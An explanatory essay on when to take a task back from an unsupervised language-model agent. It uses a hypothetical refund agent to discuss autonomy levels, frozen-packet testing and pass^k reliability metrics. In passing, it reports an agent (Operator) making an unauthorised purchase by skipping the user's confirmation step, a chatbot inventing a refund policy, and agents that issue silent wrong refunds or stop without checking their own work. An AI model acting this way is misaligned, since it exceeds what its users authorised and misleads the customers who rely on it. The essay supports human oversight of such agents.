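# When to take a task back from a language model: deciding that a capability is not reliable enough to run unsupervised

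## What is being decided when a model works unsupervised?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Once engineers connect it to other software, it can also look up a customer's order, change a booking or pay out money. In unsupervised automation, the model's decision takes effect before any person has checked it. In supervised automation, the model proposes an action and a person approves it before anything happens. Engineers must choose between the two for each kind of decision, and poor results sometimes force them to reverse that choice. Withdrawal means ending unsupervised automation of a task, wholly or for some cases.

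A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month and passes them to a refund agent that runs on a language model. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, and approves the refund, refuses it or refers the request to a member of staff. If a clerk had to confirm every decision first, they would have to read about 330 a day. If nobody confirms them, most customers get an answer within minutes, but the shop learns of the agent's mistakes only afterwards, if at all.

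### The model and its surroundings

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more models and take actions in an environment. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It feeds the model information, runs the tool calls the model requests (such as fetching an order or making a payment) and enforces limits. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together.

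Broadly, the environment is the data, tools, permissions, checks and instructions the model works with. For the refund agent, that includes the order database, the wording of the refund policy, the payment tool and any cap on the sums it will pay. A bad refund can start in any of these, even if the conversation reads well. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a courteous closing message from the refund agent is not evidence that the right sum went to the right customer.

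### Able to do a task, fit to do it alone

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently the model does it across repeated runs, varied cases and changed conditions. In test results, the difference appears as a gap between pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

In 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf, made a purchase that its user had not authorised, bypassing the step where the user should have confirmed it. Operator could complete a purchase, but it did not reliably stop before paying. If the software had left the final click to the user, the same behaviour would have produced only a bad suggestion.

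Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite that incident and then measure whether the gap is closing. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on every task in two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA consists of general-assistant work such as web research, and τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds. Newer models were substantially more accurate, but overall reliability rose only a little in those 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for all the models, though the newest ones committed far fewer violations in total.

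The test is narrow. It uses 26 customer-service tasks, because the rest of that set contained errors, and only one harness per benchmark. A language model judges the violations. The results are decent evidence that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, but they don't tell us much about how often a particular shop's agent will make errors.

Smaller models in the same study were often as consistent from run to run as larger ones, or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They say coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect.

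### From suggesting to acting alone

There are several intermediate arrangements between a model that suggests and a model that acts alone, and human factors researchers were classifying them long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading a company's own agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of underwater machines. In the scale as it stood by 2000, the computer at level 4 suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before proceeding, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards.

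Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions of a system to automate and how far. They divided a job into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage. The refund agent could fetch orders and assess claims without oversight while a clerk keeps the last step. They also cautioned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. A clerk who approves proposals all day has a different job from one who decides claims. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

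Feng and colleagues rebuilt the scale for AI agents, defining each level by the user's remaining role. The right-hand column applies their levels to the invented shop.

| Level | The person's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A clerk handles the request and asks the agent to summarise the order history |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over | The agent checks the order while the clerk writes to the customer |
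| 3 | Consultant: gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks | The agent runs the case and asks the clerk how to read an unclear clause |
| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent settles ordinary requests and waits for sign-off on large ones |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent settles every request |

Level 4 includes both supervised and unsupervised work. The agent stops for approval before actions that somebody has marked as consequential, and everything else takes effect without human review. The invented agent belongs at this level because it can refer requests to a person, but nobody checks the requests it settles without a referral. The level number therefore doesn't show how much of the work is unsupervised. An engineer who wants to know has to look at the list of actions that need approval.

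People disagree about whether a model's authority should follow from its capability. In the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises them, autonomy rises with capability. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a model with excellent benchmark scores might have to consult its user before every action, while a weaker one runs alone on simple, well-bounded work. Their view seems to describe an engineer's position better, because somebody always grants the permission. But capability does limit which permissions make sense. Safin and Balta (2026) note in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that a task which needs human approval under a weak model may be safe to hand over to a stronger one, once errors are rare enough.

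### What the agent can reach

An agent's authority determines whether a person must agree before it acts. How much its actions can change depends separately on the tools and data it can use. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator. It has a great deal of autonomy but can affect almost nothing. Another agent may have many powerful tools but ask its user's opinion at every step.

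Safin and Balta grade a model's reach in five steps. At the lowest step, the model only reasons over text that someone supplies. The next three steps are safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, and changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. The highest step is changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They insist that whether an action is reversible depends on the action and not on who authorised it. Money that the shop sends to a fraudster is equally hard to recover whether the agent or a clerk approved the transfer.

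The same model can therefore be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal page can run without approvals because it cannot alter any official record, but an agent that files contracts still needs them, at least for now. Safin and Balta argue that the less chance a person has to correct an error, the less the agent should have access to. Their argument is qualitative and has no measurements behind it, but it gives engineers an option besides adding reviewers. For instance, the refund agent could create a pending refund that can be cancelled for a day.

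The same assessment should include refusals. The shop can easily reverse a wrong refusal, but only if the customer complains, and some customers will not.

### The task class as the unit of decision

The question "is this model good enough to run alone?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies the cases and the actions. A task class is a set of cases similar enough to share one error rate and one level of authority. Anthropic observes that an agent might succeed at 90% of attempts on one task and 50% on another, and an average of the two describes neither. In the invented shop, returns of unopened goods within the return period depend mostly on dates, while claims that a parcel arrived damaged depend on photographs and on whether the customer is telling the truth, so there is no reason to expect the same error rate for both.

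Choosing the classes takes some judgement, because the average for a class that is too broad can hide its worst cases, while a class that is too narrow has too few cases to estimate an error rate. It helps if ordinary software can sort the requests, for example by order date or price, so that the sorting doesn't depend on the model being tested.

Each class then needs its own list of permitted actions. Anthropic's sample test for a support agent requires it to verify the customer's identity and keep the refund at 100 or less. Safin and Balta would build such a limit into the payment tool, so that it rejects any larger sum regardless of the model's output. The shop might also let the agent approve claims in a certain class but not refuse them.

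An engineer can take back part of a model's authority, because that authority is granted for particular classes of input and particular actions. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector office that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. At first an expert confirmed every dispatch. As accuracy improved, the office dropped that step and sent only the doubtful items to an expert. The case shows that such a split is workable, but Safin and Balta give no error rates, so we can't tell whether the office chose the right items to send. An office whose full rollout has gone badly can use the same split, leaving the easy documents to the agent and returning the rest to an expert.

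Klarna, a payments company, partly retreated from its reliance on AI. According to Fortune (2025), its chief executive said in February 2025 that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. By May he was saying that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and he promised to invest in human support. The company was recruiting freelance customer-service agents, though it described itself as "very much still AI-first". His complaint in May was about the quality of the service customers received, rather than the capability he had claimed for AI in February.

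### Two defaults

Requests keep arriving before anyone knows how well the agent handles them, so its operators need a default. They can either let the agent run unsupervised until it is shown to fail or supervise it until it is shown to work.

A policy of "automate until it is shown to fail" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, and the first people harmed by a mistake are usually outside the company. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. The customer who relied on the answer bore the cost until a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that a company is liable for what its chatbot tells people. Evidence of mistakes also arrives late and is skewed, because customers who receive money they were not owed seldom report it.

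This default seems to be common in customer service. Stacker reports a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers in May 2026, in which 74% of the companies that had deployed AI agents in customer communications had shut one down or rolled it back, often after customers had run into the failure. Sinch, which published the survey, sells communications infrastructure and has a commercial interest in the subject, and the figure counts both brief interruptions and permanent removals. Even if the true figure were much lower, many companies would still be discovering their agents' limits while the agents were serving customers.

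Under "supervise until it is shown to work", the company starts by paying reviewers and answering more slowly, so honest customers wait longer for their money. If the agent was good all along, the company gains only the knowledge that it was. But the company can see the expense in its own accounts and end it when it likes. Supervision also produces evidence. In the invented shop, the agent makes a proposal on each request and a clerk makes the decision, so the two can be compared. The value of the comparison depends on the clerk's attention. Feng and colleagues warn of approvers who disengage and rubber-stamp what they see, and if the clerk does this, the agent is in effect running unsupervised.

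The first default may well be sensible for actions that are low-stakes and easy to undo. For payments and refusals, the second seems stronger, mainly because the people who would bear the early mistakes did not agree to the trial. Feng and colleagues also propose a way to learn what an agent can do alone without testing it on customers. Their test starts with no human help and adds more each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The level of help in that final round is the least supervision the agent needs.

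Unless the conditions for ending supervision are stated, it becomes permanent by neglect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to live use, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. They add that passing should be necessary but not sufficient. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue a certificate capping an agent's autonomy for one set of specifications and one environment. A new model, prompt or tool can invalidate the certificate. In the shop, if the payment tool gains new powers, the affected requests go back to the clerks until there is new evidence.

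## Is the model failing, or its environment?

Suppose the hypothetical refund agent gets 12% of live requests wrong. The shop could repair the model's environment, such as a courier feed that reports deliveries a day late, or it could take the decision away from the model. It might waste months on repairs if the model would get the same requests wrong with perfect data, or lose a usable agent if the late feed caused most of the mistakes. The error rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the engineer has to change the environment while keeping the model fixed, and see what happens to the errors.

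### How far the environment moves the results

In August 2025 a team at OpenAI began building a software product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code. After five months the product had about a million lines of code and hundreds of internal users. Early progress was slower than the team expected. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) attributes this to an underspecified environment, in which Codex lacked the tools and internal structure it needed to work towards high-level goals.

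When Codex failed, the engineers looked for what was missing from its environment and had Codex build it. They almost never told it to try harder. They gave Codex access to the application's logs and screens, and enforced the product's architecture with tests and linters, which are programs that check code against rules. They also moved design decisions from chat threads into the code repository, where a single large instruction file had failed. It is plausible that the environment was at fault, but Lopopolo reports no comparison run, and OpenAI sells Codex. He also cautions that the results depend heavily on this repository's structure and tooling, and that other teams shouldn't expect them without a similar investment.

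*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) reports that LangChain, which makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, gpt-5.2-codex. The benchmark has 89 tasks in areas such as debugging and machine learning. The agent's most common failure was to write a solution, reread its own code, judge it fine and stop. The team rewrote the instructions to require testing and added software that intercepts the agent before it finishes and reminds it to check its work against the task.

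The gain amounts to about 12 tasks, and some of it may have come from how long the model reasoned. The agent scored 53.9% at the highest reasoning setting, where it kept running out of time, and 63.6% one setting lower. The comparison therefore used the same model under different settings. The team also found its fixes by studying failures on the same benchmark it used to report the gain, so part of the improvement might not carry over to other work. Trivedy also warns about this kind of overfitting.

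In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small coding models in each of six harnesses on the same 100 programming tasks, for 1,800 runs in all. Each model's success rate varied by 28 to 44 percentage points across harnesses. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in the OpenHands harness but only 22 in SWE-agent, while GLM-4.7-Flash solved 51 in SWE-agent, which tied for its best result. Qwen3-Coder-Next had the best overall record of the three models, but an engineer who had tried it only in SWE-agent would have rejected it.

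They then sorted the 1,100 failed runs into five types. Only 7.5% were breakdowns in the exchange between model and harness or in the software running them, but the other 92.5% can't all be attributed to the models. The largest type, runs that went in circles or used up their budget, made up 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in SWE-agent and 32% in OpenHands, so this apparent weakness of the model depended heavily on the harness. The labels are rough. Two language models assigned them and agreed on 784 of the 1,100 runs (a kappa of 0.600, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and a further model pass settled the rest. Each pairing also had only one attempt per task, which makes small differences unreliable, but a gap of 41 tasks is probably too large to dismiss for that reason.

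### When an environment is well structured

An environment is well structured if its inputs are complete and consistent, its tools work, code prevents forbidden actions, and competent people agree on the right answer. Errors that remain under those conditions are fair evidence that the model is failing.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition for judging the inputs, developed for systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a model. The context is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question, and insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A refund request fails this standard if the order record and the courier's feed give different delivery dates. However, false information can still count as sufficient, because the researchers wanted a check that works without knowing the right answer.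 The shop has to establish separately that the dates are true.

Tools can fail without a visible error. If an order lookup times out and returns an empty list, the model receives the same text it would for a customer who never ordered anything, so a refusal is a reasonable decision based on bad data.

Blocking forbidden actions in code, as with the refund cap in the payment tool, also makes the test easier to interpret, because the remaining mistakes are wrong choices among permitted actions.

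It is easy to overlook whether people agree on what the model should have done. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 18 systems on saved decision points, some from simulated airline and retail customer service. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did best nearly everywhere but was correct on only 70.9% of the customer-service decisions, the lowest figure among the six strongest systems. When the answer key called for a tool call, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, the model wrote back to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases. Whether asking for a second confirmation is a mistake depends on what the business wants, so the business can't score the model on those requests until it has decided.

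### The frozen-packet test

A packet is a saved copy of one case with everything a competent person would need to decide it. The frozen-packet test measures how often the model still decides wrongly when it has all of that information.

1. Freeze the state at the decision point. Draw a random sample of live requests, including ones the agent got right, and save the messages, the order record, the policy in force and the available actions as they stood at that moment. Leave out anything that emerged later, such as a complaint to the customer's bank.
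2. Supply every fact the decision needs. Fill gaps and correct stale records, but don't write the conclusion into the packet.
3. Give the same packets to people. At least two competent clerks decide each one separately, using only the packet, and note which facts they relied on. If they ask for something else, the packet is incomplete. If they have what they need and still disagree, the policy is unclear, so set that packet aside and keep a count of such cases.
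4. Run the model on each packet several times, with the live version, instructions and settings and a dummy payment tool. A single run isn't enough, because the model's decision can change from run to run.
5. Compare the share of wrong decisions with the live error rate on the same requests.

In the invented shop, the agent errs on 12% of live cases and on 3% of complete packets, which give it every fact it needs. Nine points of the error rate therefore come from the environment and three from the model. The 3% matters most for the decision about automation, because it estimates the error rate that would remain after perfect repairs to the environment. If the shop could not tolerate 3%, a better courier feed would not make the agent reliable enough to run unsupervised.

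The subtraction is only valid if both rates cover the same requests. Clerks probably disagree most about the hard claims, so setting aside the disputed packets leaves an easier set. The engineer has to leave those requests out of the live rate too, or they will blame the environment for errors on requests that only the live rate includes.

The model may also have failed to collect facts that were available. If the order lookup was working and the model never called it, a complete packet hides that mistake, and some of the nine points should be attributed to the model rather than its environment. The tool logs should distinguish these cases, since they record whether a call failed or was never made.

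It is harder to be sure that a packet is complete. Li, Krishnan and Padman give an exact condition for a set of facts. Let S be all the cases that would produce the same packet, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in case s. The packet is sufficient if at least one action is correct in all of them:

⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over every s in S.

For example, suppose two customers report damaged parcels with identical order details, but the shop has already refunded one of them by phone. If the packets don't mention earlier refunds, the two packets are identical but require different decisions, so no model or clerk could reliably get both right. You can find such a pair without running a model. But failing to find one among real requests doesn't prove that none exists, which is why the clerks are needed.

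A correct decision from the model doesn't prove that the packet was complete either. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Sometimes the models had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question was yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. The same is true of a guess between approving and refusing. The models also got some questions wrong when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval would not have removed all the errors. The best automatic check for sufficiency agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, so such a check is useful for screening packets but can't replace the clerks.

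### Scattered facts and summarised facts

How the packet presents its facts can change the result even when no facts are missing. Li, Krishnan and Padman showed this with 1,200 artificial cases, half of them about customer service. In each case, a record of earlier events established eight facts, and the model had to go through four rules in order and apply the first one whose condition held. Most of the systems they tested were "System One" models, which pick from a list of options in one pass without writing any text.

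One model, JEV, chose correctly in 79.1% of cases from the raw record and in every case from a bare list of the facts. Adding the four relevant facts to the end of the record raised its accuracy to 97.4%, while adding four irrelevant ones lowered it to 75.1%. When asked about the relevant facts one at a time, JEV answered almost perfectly. It had trouble using facts scattered through a long record, and often skipped one rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers, went from 92.8% to 100%, and most of its errors came from misreading the record.

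If the shop tests its agent on neat one-page summaries and then runs it on long message threads, the 3% will be too low. The engineer should therefore build the packets in the form that the repaired system will deliver. The engineer should also test a second set written as bare lists of facts. If the agent does well on the lists and badly on the threads, the easiest repair may be to add software that summarises each case first.

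Complete facts helped much less in the longer tasks from existing benchmarks. On 2,783 decision points sampled from these tasks, correct answers to the researchers' factual questions improved most systems by only three to seven points. In one simulated household, facts chosen for the decision raised JEV's accuracy by 5.3 points, while stating the next sub-goal raised it by 16.3. The frozen-packet test therefore suits a self-contained decision like a refund better than a 40-step project, where the hard part may be working out what to do next.

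### Locating the fault

Once the shop has used the test to trace nine points to the environment, it still has to find out what to repair. Engineers can remove one difficulty at a time and rerun the task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated telephone support, in which the agent must guide a customer through steps on the customer's own phone. In the default setting, the agent and a simulated customer each control some of the tools. In a second setting, the agent controls all the tools and works from a written ticket, with no conversation. In a third, the agent receives the correct sequence of actions and only has to get the customer through it.

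Success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini when the agent had to work through the customer instead of acting alone. Much of the failure therefore came from communication and coordination. Reasoning was also a limit, since success declined as tasks required more actions even without a customer. Newer models have long since replaced both, so the design of the comparison is now more useful than its numbers.

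The study also shows that an agent can fail a test because the simulated customer made a mistake. Human annotators found that the simulated customer had made an error serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telephone-support ones. An engineer who tests with simulated customers has to check them for errors too.

Replay does something similar for a single failure. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes ContextEvo, a system that revises how a harness selects, stores and presents information. ContextEvo keeps a failed run fixed up to a chosen decision, edits only what the model sees at that point, and samples the next action several times with the original text and several times with the edited text. If the refund agent usually refuses a claim but usually approves it when the text includes the correct delivery date,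 not having that date is a likely cause of the failure.

On 46 long computer tasks, ContextEvo scored 44.8% with replay and 41.1% without it. The difference was larger on the tasks it had not learned from (43.1% against 35.3%), but the figures are uncertain because there were so few tasks. Replay measures only the effect on the next action, as Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so a change that improves that action may still end in a wrong refund.

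Other methods follow a step's consequences to the end of the run. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several small corrections to one step, and the system reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success, so one lucky rerun could implicate a harmless step. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples a step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, which makes luck easier to recognise.

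Handing the log of a failed run to a language model and asking what went wrong would save work, but the answers are poor so far. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, report that GPT-5.1, the best model they tried this way, was right 18.15% of the time. Their system, AgentScope, first converts the log into a structured graph and then checks it for ten kinds of failure. It located the failing step in 25–78% of 126 cases from automatically generated agent systems, and in 22–34% of 58 cases from hand-built ones. On runs into which the researchers had injected known faults, it scored 28–54%.

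Newer models may diagnose failures better, but part of the difficulty is in the problem itself. Bi and colleagues distinguish "insufficient context", where the input lacks essential information, from "context miss", where the model overlooks information it already has. Both can produce the same wrong refusal, but the shop would repair its data in the first case and question the model's reliability in the second. An automated diagnosis can suggest which step to replay, but it isn't accurate enough to determine how much of the error rate is due to the model and how much to its environment.

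### The objection that the model is never to blame

Some practitioners would reject the division between model failures and environment failures. *Agent Harness Engineering*, an essay on building agents, criticises engineers who blame the model and wait for the next version. It quotes a write-up by HumanLayer: "it's not a model problem. It's a configuration problem." The essay argues that a failure usually has a cause that someone can identify and fix. If the agent didn't know a convention, engineers can write it down, and if it ran a destructive command, they can block that command.

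This is good working advice, and the results from LangChain and from Zhao and colleagues support it. As a general claim, though, it can't be disproved, because for any wrong decision someone can describe an environment in which the model would have been right, even if only one where the instructions contain the answer. In a sensible application of the advice, Li, Krishnan and Padman asked JEV only for individual facts and let ordinary code apply the rules, and accuracy rose from 79.1% to 99.6%. The shop should do the same wherever its policy is explicit enough. But the improvement is not evidence that the model can make the decision alone, since the model only supplies facts to the code that makes it.

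If clerks decide correctly from the same packets, the environment is good enough for a competent decision-maker, and the model's 3% is a shortfall in the model. A defender of the model can reply that clerks know things nobody has written down. A veteran clerk may remember that one courier marks parcels as delivered too early. Lopopolo makes a related point about Codex, which had no access to knowledge in chat threads or people's heads. Recently hired clerks with only the packet and the written policy make a fairer comparison. If they get a case wrong too, the defender is right about that case.

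One more repair might still help, so before starting, the engineer sets a budget for how much time and money the shop will spend on the environment, and repeats the test when it runs out. Any remaining error counts against automating this task with this model, even if a better environment is conceivable. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but wrong decisions keep harming customers while the repairs go on, and a repair that nobody will pay for can't help them. The packet result also helps to set the budget. The environment accounts for nine of the twelve percentage points of error, so repairs are worth a serious attempt. If the error rate on complete packets had been close to 12%, repairs could have achieved very little and the shop could have stopped at once.

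Such a verdict applies only to the model version tested. When Li, Krishnan and Padman repeated 2,783 of JEV's decisions five days later, 96.3% matched, so even a hosted model with an unchanged name may need another test. The shop should keep its packets for retesting, which takes little work because the clerks have already supplied the answers.

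## How is the reliability of a decision measured?

The refund agent in the invented shop still gets 3% of complete packets wrong. It may fail on the same 3% of packets every time, or it may have a 3% chance of failing on any packet. The shop would see about the same number of wrong refunds either way, but the two problems need different remedies. An engineer has to run the agent several times on the same cases to tell them apart.

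### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an engineer runs the agent n times on one case and it decides correctly c times. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The standard estimates for that case are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success. The fraction in the pass^k formula is the share that contain only successes. The engineer then averages each estimate over all the cases. For example, if the agent gets a case right in 18 of 20 runs, the estimate of pass^10 for that case is C(18, 10) / C(20, 10), or about 24%.

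pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests. A refund takes effect at the first attempt, so pass^k is closer to what the shop needs to know.

Raising the overall success rate to the power k gives pass^k without repeated runs only if every case is equally hard for the agent. If θ is the agent's chance of success on a given case, pass^k is the average of θ^k over the cases. This is never less than the overall success rate (the average of θ) raised to the power k, and it is often far larger.

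Suppose two agents each decide 90% of cases correctly. A steady agent always succeeds on nine-tenths of the cases and always fails on the rest, so its pass^10, the chance that all ten attempts at a case succeed, is 90%. An erratic agent has an independent 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any case, so its pass^10 is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The order is reversed on pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is 90% for the steady agent and almost 100% for the erratic one.

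With 10,000 requests a month, each agent would make about 1,000 wrong decisions. If the steady agent's failures have something visible in common, such as a claim that the parcel arrived damaged, the shop can give those requests to clerks and let the agent handle the rest. The erratic agent has no such safe subset, because it will get a tenth of the remaining requests wrong whichever ones the shop takes away. A high pass^10 relative to the success rate shows that failures are concentrated in certain requests, but the shop still has to find a way to recognise those requests before the agent decides them.

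The shop could make the erratic agent more reliable by running it three times on each request and taking the majority answer. If its errors are independent from run to run, this would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Voting wouldn't help the steady agent, which would give the same wrong answer three times. Real agents fall between the two, so voting usually helps less than this, and the shop pays for three runs.

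### Repeating a case and varying the case

Running one refund request ten times shows how much the decision depends on chance, while ten different requests of the same type show whether the agent can handle different customers, products and sums. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports some tests of both kinds. It tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms, including 330 on ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT requests.

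They repeated the full ServiceNow set three times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the overall success rate was stable, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points depending on the type of agent. But the overall rate can be stable even when different tasks fail in each run. On 330 tasks, the erratic agent's success rate would have a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points. It would fail about 33 tasks in each run, and only about three of those would fail again in the next.

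Bechard and colleagues also generated ten versions of each type of ServiceNow task, keeping the operation the same but changing the records and values. They use success across the ten versions as a stand-in for pass^k that needs no extra runs. This is closer to the shop's situation, since two customers rarely send identical requests. However, if the agent handles nine versions and fails the tenth, the tenth may be harder or the agent may have been unlucky, and only repeating the tenth can show which. The shop therefore needs several runs on each of many different packets. How many depends on how low an error rate it wants to establish.

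### What repeated runs have found

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, giving each of 18 models 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks in their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. In each attempt, the agent talks to a simulated user and changes records through tools. Software then compares the final database with the correct one and fails the attempt if any change is missing, wrong or extra.

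| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra has a pass@1 of 58.31% and a reported pass^20 of 46.89%. Raising 58.31% to the 20th power gives only about 0.002%. Astra is therefore fairly close to the steady agent, while Kimi-K3, which has almost the same pass@1, is much more like the erratic one. GPT-5.4's pass@1 is seven points higher than Astra's, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt is 103 higher for Astra. If a company can tell in advance which requests a model handles dependably, the model with the lower average may well be the better candidate for partial automation.

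The counts are safer to compare than the published pass^20 figures. Li, Ko and colleagues say they estimated pass^20 as (c/20)^20, where c is the number of successes, so a task with 19 successes still gets 36% credit. If only tasks with 20 successes count, Astra's figure is 45.6%. Opus 5's published figure, 47.53%, exactly matches its share under this strict count, so the two models' published figures may have been calculated differently.

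The 20 attempts were also not exact repetitions. The opening request stayed the same, but another language model played the user and worded its later messages differently each time, so some of the variation comes from the conversation. Technical errors in the system counted as failures too. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark of whole systems, but they mean the "sometimes" column does not measure only the model's randomness.

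Many of the failures were silent errors, meaning wrong decisions that look normal and produce no error message. Among 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models, 81% ended cleanly after the agent had used a tool that changes records. In 67% of the failures, the last tool response contained no explicit error. A shop that counted completed conversations would have recorded most of these failures as successes.

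The same gap appears when agents operate a computer through its screen. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5, now an old model, ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on about 36% (pass^10), so on roughly 42% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

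They then looked for causes, running each task three times. One possible cause was temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next words. They set it to zero in three smaller models to remove this randomness. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two models but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. For all three models, that share was still lower than the share solved in an average run. Setting the temperature to zero is therefore not a dependable fix.

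Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, the share solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a smaller gain for Kimi 2.5. They took the clarifications from the grading scripts, which a live agent would not have, so the gains are probably larger than they would be in real use. Still, an agent can seem erratic because an instruction, such as a vague refund policy, has two sensible readings and it chooses a different one each time.

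### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divide reliability into four dimensions, of which repeatability is one, adapting their scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They use twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, to measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability) and does limited harm when it fails (safety).

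| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
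| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Rewording | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
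| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, graded 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Safety is scored separately, as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues separate it because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average.

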